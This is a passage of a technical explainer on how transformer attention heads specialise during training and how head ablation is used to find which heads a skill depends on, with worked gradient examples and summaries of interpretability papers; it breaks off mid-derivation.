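# How attention heads come to carry specific skills in training, and how ablation identifies the head that carries one

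## What does it mean for an attention head to carry a skill?

Most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It has a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head selects which earlier positions to read from and what to copy from them. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

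Before training, the heads in a layer share the same design and differ only in their random initial weights. Specialisation is the process by which they come to serve different functions, and it leaves traces in the weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely the directions in which one head writes align with the directions a later head uses to form its keys (a term explained below). In a GPT-2 with random weights, alignment differed from chance by more than two standard deviations for about 4% of head pairs, compared with 89% in the trained model.

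Once heads differ, researchers can test which of them a particular ability depends on, usually by removing a head and measuring the ability again.

### One layer, step by step

At every position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and each head and layer adds its output to it. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors:

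$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together give the attention score, a raw measure of how well the two positions match:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A language model has to predict what comes later, so position $i$ has access only to itself and to earlier positions. Over those positions a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

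$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights always sum to 1, raising the first score from 2 to 4 increases that position's weight to 0.94 and leaves 0.06 for the other two, even though their scores have not changed.

The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. A final matrix, the output projection, maps the result back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), follows the attention heads and adds its own output. The MLP transforms each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions.

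*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) showed that a head's work has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, while the value matrix and output projection determine what it copies from there and what effect the copy has.

### The layer's output as a sum over heads

Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in an attention layer contribute separately to its output, which is a sum of one term per head. Textbook descriptions make the heads look entangled because they join the heads' result vectors end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output projection $W_O$. Cutting $W_O$ into blocks of columns, one block per head, turns that product into the sum.

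$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1} \\ r_i^{2} \\ \vdots \\ r_i^{H} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

The layer multiplies each head's result, $r_i^{h}$, by that head's own slice of the output projection, which is 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small, and adds up the products. This sum lets us discuss one head at a time. All heads in a layer receive the same input, so none depends on what the others in that layer compute. Setting $r_i^{h}$ to zero for one head therefore removes exactly one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

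The clean separation holds only within the layer. When a head is removed, later layers read a residual stream that lacks its contribution, and their own outputs may change. Models also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it (layer normalisation), so a missing contribution slightly changes the scale of everything else. The separation within a layer still holds in grouped-query attention, a newer design used in Llama 3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists it among the common variants. Several heads share keys and values in this design, but each has its own queries and its own slice of the output projection, so the layer's output is still a sum over heads.

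The formula also shows that a head has to be removed before the output projection, because afterward each of the 768 output numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the output after this mixing. The code therefore removed part of every head's contribution in the layer without fully removing any head.

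### The running example: induction heads

The best-studied specialised head is the induction head. After a sequence A B ... A, it attends to the B that followed the first A and raises the probability that the model predicts B next. In a story that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", it makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this can also worsen predictions. As such heads formed in training, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice.

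An induction head cannot do this alone. Take the four tokens A B C A, with the model about to predict the fifth.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 2 it reads position 1 and adds a trace of A to the residual stream. Position 2 now holds B together with the information that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the A at position 4. That query matches the key at position 2, because the key now reflects the preceding A. Position 2 gets a high score and, after softmax, most of the weight.
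3. The value vector at position 2 carries B. The induction head's slice of the output projection writes it into the residual stream at position 4 in a form that raises the probability of B.

If A has not occurred before, the head puts its attention weight on the first token and copies almost nothing. Many heads have this default, known as an attention sink.

A standard one-layer model cannot form induction heads because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector at B contains nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models learned to use longer contexts, which normally help them little.

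The dependence also appears in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and its accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from 4.05% to zero. With matched random heads removed instead, accuracy was 4.40%. The very low starting accuracy limits what this comparison can show. In OLMoE, a third model given the same test, removing random heads also reduced accuracy substantially, from 4.80% to 1.30%, while removing the previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30%.

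### Skills and carriers

From here on, a skill is a behaviour with its own test set and score, because "copying" or "arithmetic" alone is too vague to test a head against. Barez and colleagues define behaviours the same way, as a collection of prompts plus a number computed from the model's output.

Two tests of copying illustrate why the choice of test matters. Huang gave GPT-2 small four common words, then the first three again, and scored the probability of the fourth. The model got 99.5% of 200 such items right. Wang used blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better the model predicted the repeat than the original. For GPT-2 small the difference was 12.4 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability based on natural logarithms). Both tests are reasonable, but a head could matter more for one than for the other, so a statement about "the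 copying head" should specify the test used.

A carrier of a skill is a head whose removal lowers the score on that skill clearly more than removing matched heads does, and more than it lowers other skills. "Carrier" is a working term, not a standard one. Papers in the field speak of "task-specific heads", as *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) does, or name a head after its attention pattern. In symbols, let $M_s$ be the score on skill $s$ and define the drop

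$$\Delta_h(s) = M_s(\text{full model}) - M_s(\text{model without head } h)$$

Head $h$ carries skill $s$ if $\Delta_h(s)$ clearly exceeds $\Delta_{h'}(s)$ for comparable heads $h'$, and also exceeds $\Delta_h(s')$ for other skills $s'$. The first condition excludes skills that any damage to the model would harm, and the second excludes heads that every skill depends on.

Comparing drops across skills requires a common scale. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which is the size of the drop on the target skill divided by the sum of the sizes of the drops on all tested skills, including the target. If removing a head lowers performance by 0.6 on copying and by 0.1 on each of two other tasks, the head's specificity score for copying is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The score depends on which other tasks the experimenter includes.

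Some heads meet both conditions, at least as a group. *Steering at the Source* (2026) zeroed a small set of heads in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to govern the style and persona of its answers, and the persona score fell sharply. Zeroing random heads produced no such fall, and zeroing the persona heads left scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, roughly unchanged.

Other heads affect a skill when removed but have not been shown to carry it by the definition above. Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and picked the five that mattered most for copying. On fresh examples, removing one of these five worsened copying by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But the removals also hurt an unrelated arithmetic task, and the extra harm to copying relative to arithmetic was not reliably larger than it was for random heads.

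### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a head "does" copying, they may mean that the head's attention looks right for copying, that the model depends on the head to copy, or that the head performs the computation. These claims require different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

Whether the attention looks right is a matter of measurement alone. Researchers run the model on a sequence of $N$ random tokens repeated once and record where each head puts its weight. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual pattern score for induction:

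$$\text{pattern score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

The first token of the sequence repeats at position $N+1$, and the token that followed it the first time is at position 2, so the first term is the attention weight that position $N+1$ puts on position 2. The formula averages this with the corresponding weights for every later token except the last. The tokens are random so that knowledge of which words usually go together doesn't help. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) used 128 random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3, where chance is about 0.008. The score takes little compute and requires no intervention, but it measures only where the head attends, not what it copies or whether anything later in the model uses the copy.

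In GPT-2 small, the heads whose attention patterns look most like induction can differ from the heads whose removal most damages copying. Wang's five strongest induction heads by attention pattern are L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 (L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5, counting from zero). Huang's five most damaging removals for copying were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. The lists have no head in common. The two tests of copying differed, which may explain part of the mismatch, but four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where damage spreads to everything downstream.

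Wang removed all five induction heads in GPT-2 small together, by replacing their outputs with averages, and eliminated 60.8% of the model's gain from repetition. The same procedure on the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large eliminated only 3.6%. Both models have heads with the right pattern, but only GPT-2 small depends heavily on the five that were removed. Measures of attention can also miss a head that matters. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), describes one such head, L30H7. Removing heads one by one showed that it was the most sycophancy-specific head in the data.

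A component that a model needs for a skill may not perform the computation itself. Fittschen and colleagues give a clear example, though it involves an MLP rather than a head. When they zeroed the output of the first layer's MLP in their model, the induction circuit failed. The previous-token head's pattern score fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the induction head's fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the MLP's output with its average, a constant, the scores were 1.00 and 0.80, and most of the copying returned. The heads relied on the MLP for a fixed background signal, which can't match tokens because it is the same for every token.

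*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a stricter test for heads. If a head computes part of an answer, transplanting its output from one prompt into another should push the second answer in the corresponding direction. None of the representative heads and head sets tested passed cleanly, even where the model depended on them. Huang ranks such findings in four ascending levels: correlation, the effect of an intervention, a specific contribution and a mechanistic role. Removing a head can establish the middle two. Establishing a mechanistic role requires an account of what the head reads, what it writes and how later parts of the model use it. Such an account exists for the induction circuit in small models, but not for most heads.

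### One carrier, a split or a duplicate

The definition of a carrier applies to a single head, but a skill can be spread across several. In an invented example, a model has a layer with two heads and is tested on 100 questions. It answers a question correctly if the two heads together write at least one unit of signal in favour of the right token. With both heads intact, it scores 100 in each of the arrangements below.

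| Arrangement | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Score without head 1 | Score without head 2 | Score without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Split within each question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split between questions | 1 on half of them, else 0 | 1 on the other half, else 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If removing only head 1 makes the score collapse, the experimenter still cannot tell whether head 1 carries the skill alone or is one of a pair that are both needed. In the duplicated arrangement, each head performs the whole computation, so removing either one alone changes nothing and neither counts as a carrier. The experimenter has to remove both to detect the skill. Real heads can overlap in a similar way. In a 14-million-parameter model studied in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing two heads together impaired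 the handling of ambiguous words more consistently over training than removing either one alone.

The choice of score also matters. Suppose the experimenter records the amount of signal instead of right and wrong answers. Removing one head then halves the total in both cases, from 1 to 0.5 in the split within each question and from 2 to 1 in the duplicated case. Whether the heads count as splitting the skill or duplicating it depends on how much signal a correct answer requires, which in turn depends on the rest of the model.

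## What does a gradient step do to a head's attention scores?

Gradient descent builds a skill through many small changes to the weights, whether the skill ends up in one head or several. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss $L$. For a language model, $L$ is minus the log of the probability the model assigned to the true next token, summed over all positions. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which $L$ changes as that weight increases. The program multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from that weight.

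A gradient step changes both where an attention head reads and what it copies. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the two changes for a single head and shows how each reinforces the other.

### The gradient on a score

The derivation starts at the head's output and works backward. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $r_i$, the head's result at position $i$ before the output projection:

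$$u_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}$$

This error signal is a vector of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. It points in the direction that would increase the loss, so moving $r_i$ slightly the opposite way reduces the loss.

1. The result is a weighted sum of value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Slightly more weight on position $j$ adds slightly more of $v_j$, which changes the loss at the rate
$$b_{ij} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = u_i \cdot v_j$$
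A negative $b_{ij}$ means that reading more from position $j$ would reduce the loss.

2. The weights cannot change independently, because they sum to one. Raising the score $s_{ij}$ increases the weight on $j$ and takes weight from every other position in proportion to what that position has:
$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij}), \qquad \frac{\partial a_{ik}}{\partial s_{ij}} = -a_{ik}\,a_{ij} \quad (k \ne j)$$

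3. The chain rule multiplies each change in weight by its effect on the loss and adds the products:
$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik} b_{ik}\Big)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the average of $b$ over all positions, weighted by the attention they currently receive. It equals $u_i \cdot r_i$, so the gradient can also be written as $a_{ij}\, u_i \cdot (v_j - r_i)$. It therefore depends on the difference between the value at position $j$ and the mixture that the head already outputs.

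Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a score rises when $b_{ij}$ is below the average, which means that the value at $j$ reduces the loss more than the current mixture does. The score can fall even at a useful position. If $b_{ij}$ is $-0.2$ and the average is $-0.5$, reading from $j$ reduces the loss, but less than the current mixture does, so the score falls. The gradients for one query add up to zero, so when one score rises, at least one other falls.

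Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, uses the same formula. Suppose a program picks an action $c$ with softmax probability $\pi(c)$ and earns the reward $R(c)$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that action's score as $\pi(c)$ times the amount by which $R(c)$ exceeds the average reward. Replacing probabilities with attention weights and rewards with $-b_{ij}$ gives the attention formula with its sign reversed, because reinforcement learning increases reward while attention training decreases loss. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves this equivalence and interprets attention training as a policy-gradient update with the average reward as its baseline.

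The match is exact, but the baseline arises for different reasons. Reinforcement-learning programs usually try one action at a time and subtract a baseline to reduce the noise in their estimates. A head reads all positions at once, without sampling, and the average appears in its gradient because the attention weights must sum to one.

### From scores to weights

A model does not store attention scores, so training can change them only through the matrices behind the queries and keys, which the head applies to every text. For one position, the score gradients change the query by

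$$\Delta q_i = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_j a_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik} b_{ik}\Big) k_j$$

A gradient step moves the query toward the keys of positions that are better than average and away from the keys of positions that are worse. The keys change by a matching formula that uses the queries.

In the induction example A B C A, suppose that reading position 2 already makes B more likely. Position 2 then helps the prediction more than average, so the gradient step moves the query from the second A toward the key at position 2, which contains the previous-token head's information that the preceding token was A. The step does this by changing $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it also alters scores in other texts. Over thousands of steps, a reading pattern that helps in many texts builds up, while changes that help in only one text tend to cancel out.

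### The gradient on a value, and the loop between the two

Every position that attends to $j$ passes part of its error signal back to $v_j$, in proportion to its attention weight. The value therefore changes by

$$\Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i a_{ij} u_i$$

When two positions attend equally to $j$ and have equal and opposite error signals, their contributions cancel and the value at $j$ doesn't change. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the value moves in the direction that helps the first position, at 0.8 times the strength of its error signal. Values thus adapt to the positions that attend to them most.

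Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured the gradient at the first token in language models of up to nine billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. It was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens, because attention sinks cause error signals from the whole text to accumulate at the first token. In a one-billion-parameter model they trained, most of the excess came through the value vectors, with a smaller share through the keys. The first token's query received no gradient. That token can attend only to itself, so its $b$ always equals the average and the score formula gives zero.

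Agarwal and colleagues combine the score and value updates into a feedback loop:

1. If $v_j$ reduces the loss at position $i$ more than average, the score $s_{ij}$ rises, and the weight $a_{ij}$ rises with it.
2. The larger weight gives $u_i$ more influence on $v_j$, which moves further in the direction that helps position $i$.
3. The value at $j$ now beats the average by a wider margin, which pushes the score up harder.

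In a small example, one query attends to three positions, each with a score of 0 and so a weight of 1/3. Every vector is a single number, with $u = 1$ and values of $-0.6$, 0.3 and 0.3. The learning rate is 1, and $u$ stays fixed. Because $u$ is positive, lowering the head's output reduces the loss, so position 1 has the useful value.

The weighted average of $b$ is 0, so the score gradient is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-0.6) = -0.2$ for position 1 and 0.1 for each of the others. Subtracting these gradients from the scores gives new scores of 0.2, $-0.1$ and $-0.1$, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.403, 0.299 and 0.299.

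The values change in the same step. Each had a weight of 1/3, so each falls by 0.333, and the gap between position 1 and the others stays at 0.9. At the second step the weights are no longer equal, so the value at position 1 falls by 0.403 and the others by 0.299, which widens the gap to about 1.004. The table continues the calculation, and each row gives the state just before the step.

| Step | Weight on position 1 | Gap between the values | Score gradient on position 1 |
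|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.900 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 0.403 | 0.900 | −0.217 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 1.004 | −0.251 |
| 6 | 0.782 | 2.115 | −0.361 |
| 11 | 0.969 | 6.292 | −0.187 |

The gradient on the score grows until the sixth step. It then shrinks, even though the gap between the values keeps widening, because the head has little attention weight left to shift. Early on, the head's output changes mainly because the values change. The first step lowers the output by 0.396, of which 0.333 comes from the new values and 0.063 from the new attention weights.

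In a real model $u$ shrinks as predictions improve, which slows the loop, so how far attention concentrates depends on how quickly the error fades. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied this in a model with one value matrix and one list of scores. They trained it in infinitely small steps from equal weights, using logistic loss, the two-outcome version of the loss that language models minimise. They proved that the position with the most useful value stays in the lead, that its advantage keeps growing, and that its weight tends to 1. With squared error the loop also operates, but the error fades soon enough that attention concentrates only partly.

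The proof depends on training scores and values together. It also assumes that the error signal stays along one fixed direction, which it need not do in a transformer. In simulations by Varre and colleagues, attention still concentrated when this assumption failed. To test the role of softmax, they replaced it with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately and so removes the comparison with the average. The weights no longer polarised in this way. They also compared two existing seven-billion-parameter language models, one using softmax and the other sigmoid attention, matched for settings and computing power. The softmax heads put a clearly larger share of their attention on a single token.

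### Why some scores hardly move

The score gradient contains the factor $a_{ij}$, so the score of a position that gets almost no attention barely changes, however useful the position's value is. Mei and colleagues show the same effect in a program that chooses among three actions with rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the best action has a probability of 0.002 and the others have 0.498 and 0.5, the average reward is almost a full point below the maximum, but the gradient on the best action's score is only about 0.002.

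Long texts create this problem from the start, because nearly equal weights over 512 tokens give each position only about 0.002. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified attention layer in *The emergence of sparse attention*, in which one position out of $T$ determines the answer. At first the weight matrix that turns the token there into an answer has learned nothing, so attending to one position lowers the loss no more than attending to another, and the scores get no useful gradient. The matrix has to improve first, and it improves slowly because its gradient is also scaled by the relevant position's attention weight of $1/T$. Once the matrix has learned something useful, attention starts to shift and the feedback loop begins. The loss barely changes for a long time and then drops sharply. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to $T$.

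In an older experiment, models sometimes failed to learn a task when they could not learn the content first. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, worked with translation models that combined attention with an earlier kind of network. The models still learned which words translate into which when their attention weights were frozen at equal values. The researchers then tried a copying task in which every input was a reordering of the same 40 words. Under equal attention, all of these inputs give the same average, so no input word becomes associated with any particular output word, and the model sometimes failed to learn the task. The same architecture succeeded in all 20 runs when the only change was to the training data, with each input containing 40 words drawn from a list of 60.

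A head also stops learning where to read when one position takes nearly all the weight. The gradient on the leading score contains the factor $a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij})$, which falls from 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 to about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. The other positions have tiny gradients because their weights are tiny. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes this as complete gradient vanishing and proposes a modified softmax to counter it.

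Modest differences in score are enough to cause saturation. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) gives a bound for this: if one score leads all the others by at least $\Delta$, the other $T - 1$ positions have a combined weight of at most $(T-1)e^{-\Delta}$. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a lead of 15 limits that combined weight to about 0.0003.

Saturation mainly stops changes in where the head attends. The value at the chosen position can keep changing because its weight is close to 1, so it receives the error signal at almost full strength. Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect attention patterns to settle early while values continue to improve. Attention can also settle without concentrating if every position the head attends to is equally useful, so that none is better than the average. A head that is saturated on one text may spread its attention on another, where gradients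 still reach its query and key matrices.

### Several heads, one error signal

The heads of a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, which links their gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's summed attention output at position $i$. Since head $h$ contributes $W_O^h r_i^h$ to that sum, its own error signal is

$$u_i^h = (W_O^h)^\top g_i$$

$g_i$ is the same for every head, and only the slice of the output projection differs. If reducing the error requires a change in a direction that a head's slice cannot write to, that head receives no signal from the error.

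When one head improves a prediction, it therefore weakens the error signal that the other heads receive from that prediction. Suppose the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.2. The gradient on that token's logit, its raw score before the final softmax, is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. If one head learns to raise the probability to 0.9, the gradient becomes $-0.1$, and every head receives roughly an eighth of its former error signal on that prediction. Predictions that the first head didn't improve still produce their full signal.

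Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, write out this coupling for a simplified layer with $H$ heads trained on squared error. If $G$ is the target and $P$ is what the heads produce together, each head's value matrix and attention weights change according to

$$\dot V_h = (G - P)\, s_h, \qquad \dot s_h = \Pi(s_h)^2\, V_h^\top (G - P)$$

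The dots stand for rates of change, and $s_h$ is the list of head $h$'s attention weights. The matrix $\Pi(s_h)$ plays the same role as the average in the single-head formula, and it becomes zero when one position has all the weight. The remaining error, $G - P$, appears in every head's equations. Heads that start alike therefore receive identical updates and stay alike, so they need some initial difference to specialise. In the case that Yüksel and colleagues solved, identical heads started with a bias toward the most influential position. They all came to attend to it, and each supplied $1/H$ of the required output. The remaining error then contains only the weaker patterns, which continue to produce gradients.

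Even with a shared error signal, some heads may learn much faster than others. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token leaves little for the other tokens, so their scores and values get small gradients. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the average weight that heads in standard language models place on tokens other than the first. During training, these averages became more unequal within layers and then levelled off. Fu and colleagues suggest that heads that become dominant early get a disproportionate share of the updates. The gradient formulas make that plausible, but the measurements show only the growing inequality, not its cause.

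### What the derivation assumes

The score and value formulas are exact at any one moment for any head whose error signal is known. Using them to predict the result of a step gives a first-order approximation, which is accurate only when the step is small. In the three-position example, the predicted drop in the output after the first step is 0.393, close to the actual 0.396 even at a learning rate of 1. Over many steps the error signal changes, because every other part of the model is training too. Agarwal and colleagues analyse one head in one layer, without residual connections or layer normalisation, and leave the question of how heads interact unanswered.

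They also assume plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient need not mean a small step. Zucchet and colleagues found that a small transformer learned their task much more slowly when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the factor $a_{ij}$ still determines which positions influence the update most, but it is a less reliable guide to how long a head will take to learn.

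Agarwal and colleagues compare the whole process to expectation-maximisation, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. That method alternates between estimating how strongly each data point belongs to each cluster and moving each cluster's centre to the weighted average of its points. Attention weights resemble the degrees of membership, and value vectors the centres. The analogy explains why values come to serve the positions that read them. But gradient descent updates scores and values together, and there is no explicit likelihood for the two operations to maximise. Agarwal and colleagues call the comparison an "interpretive framework" and do not prove that it guarantees steady improvement.

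Their main experiment gives limited support to the idea that faster-moving values help attention specialise. A single head learned to predict sequences of eight symbols, either with the same learning rate for all weights or with a rate ten times higher for the value weights. With the higher value rate, it took about 430 steps on average to reach the loss that the uniform rate reached after 1,000. But the larger steps alone could also explain the speed-up, because the experiment did not include a run with a higher rate for every weight.

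## Why do heads that start out alike come to do different things?

Identical heads receive identical updates, so heads can specialise only if they differ at the start and training enlarges the difference. Researchers have worked out in detail how training does this in a few simplified attention layers.

### Symmetry between heads

Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for all the weights of two heads in one layer, meaning their query, key and value matrices and their slices of the output projection. The layer adds the heads' outputs together, so exchanging the two sets of weights leaves the sum and the loss unchanged:

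$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(\theta_2, \theta_1)$$

The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways, and the layer computes the same function in every order. This property is called permutation symmetry. Because of it, a head's number doesn't indicate any particular function until the head has learned one in training.

Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient for head 1 equals the gradient that head 2 would receive after the exchange. If the heads are identical, the exchange changes nothing, so both receive the same gradient and the same update, and they remain identical.

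The random choice of training text cannot make two identical heads differ, because both are trained on the same batch and the equation holds for the loss on any batch. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for ordinary neural networks. If two units in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, stochastic gradient descent keeps them the same for every learning rate, batch size and sequence of batches. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the same result to study how networks behave near such symmetric states. Neither proof is specific to attention heads, but the argument above covers them.

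In practice, heads start with different random weights, so no two are exactly alike. Sampling noise then matters, because the same batch pushes two slightly different heads in slightly different directions. Dropout, which blanks out random parts of the computation during training, can separate even exact copies if it acts on each head independently.

Noise can also pull units together. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two nearly identical units along one direction. Chen, Kunin and colleagues approximate training near $\delta = 0$ by a random process in which the logarithm of the difference drifts at the rate

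$$-\Big(L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} D''(0)\Big)$$

$L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss as the units move apart, which is negative if moving apart lowers the loss. $D''(0)$ measures how fast the noise grows with the difference between them. It is never negative and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The units separate only if the gain from separating outweighs the noise term. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found neurons in trained networks that had collapsed into copies of each other, but they did not test attention heads.

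### How a small lead grows

A toy model of attention, with no softmax and no text, shows how training can enlarge a difference between two heads. The heads contribute $a_1$ and $a_2$ toward a target of 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2$. The contributions start at 0.02 and 0.01 and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The outcome depends on how many learned numbers the model multiplies to produce each contribution. Suppose that $a = w^n$, a product of $n$ equal factors. The gradient pushes each factor at a rate equal to the remaining error times the product of the other factors, which gives

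$$\frac{da}{dt} = n\,(1 - a_1 - a_2)\,a^{\,2 - 2/n}$$

The remaining error is the same for both heads. It determines when growth stops, while the power of $a$ determines how the heads compare.

| Factors per head | Growth rate is proportional to | Final $a_1$ | Final $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | $a$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | $a^{4/3}$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | $a^{3/2}$ | 0.94 | 0.06 |

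With one factor, both heads gain the same amount, so the early lead hardly matters. With two, they grow by the same percentage, so the 2:1 ratio persists. With four, the leading head also grows by a larger percentage, about 1.4 times as fast at the start, and ends up making nearly all of the combined contribution. An attention head has four learned matrices, so the four-factor case is the closest analogue.

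The scale of the starting values also matters. Four-factor heads that start at 0.002 and 0.001 end at 0.99 and 0.01, while those that start at 0.2 and 0.1 end at 0.77 and 0.23. Smaller initial weights leave more time for the lead to grow before the error disappears. Many theorems about specialisation assume small initial weights.

Something similar happens in linear attention, which omits the softmax. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained several linear attention heads to fit a linear rule from examples in the prompt. They found that training moves from one saddle to the next. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some directions, so progress stalls there before resuming. When the initial weights are small, one head grows at each stage while the others stay near zero.

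The toy model has only one target, so it can explain why one head dominates but not why different heads learn different tasks. That requires several tasks, with a different head leading on each.

### One head for each task

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied such a case with softmax in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*. Their model is a single attention layer. Each prompt contains $L$ example inputs with their outputs, and one new input whose output the layer has to predict. A linear rule connects inputs to outputs and changes with every prompt, so the layer must infer it from the examples.

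The rule consists of $I$ independent tasks. Up to a fixed rotation, task $i$ uses its own block of $d_i$ input coordinates and determines one coordinate of the output. Every prompt contains all the tasks. A head can help with a task by averaging the examples' outputs, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new input.

Dividing the tasks among heads reduces the error because each head has only one set of attention weights per prompt. A single head handling every task must compare inputs on all the blocks, so it cannot give the most weight to the best examples for each task. When there are as many heads as tasks and the tasks are alike, the best single-head model has about $H$ times the error of the trained $H$-head model.

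Two numbers describe how involved head $h$ is in task $i$. The reading strength $\omega_i^h$, a product of a query factor and a key factor, measures how much the task's coordinates affect the head's attention scores. The writing strength $\mu_i^h$, a product of a value factor and an output factor, measures how much the head contributes to the task's output.

The theorem, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues label "Optimal Head Takes All", has these assumptions:

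- Training follows gradient flow on the average loss over all possible prompts, so there is no sampling noise.
- There are at least as many heads as tasks, and the prompts are long, with the number of input coordinates growing in proportion to the number of examples.
- The initial weights are small, and each head's matrices already respect the boundaries between tasks.
- All heads start with the same reading strength. Their writing strengths differ, and for every task one head leads all the others by at least a fixed fraction.

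Under these conditions, the head that leads on a task at the start leads throughout training. By the end, the other heads' writing strengths on that task are smaller by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the key vectors' length. Their reading strengths stay near their tiny starting values.

Early in training, a feedback loop produces this result. Marking the leading head with a star, Chen, Sheen and colleagues obtain approximately

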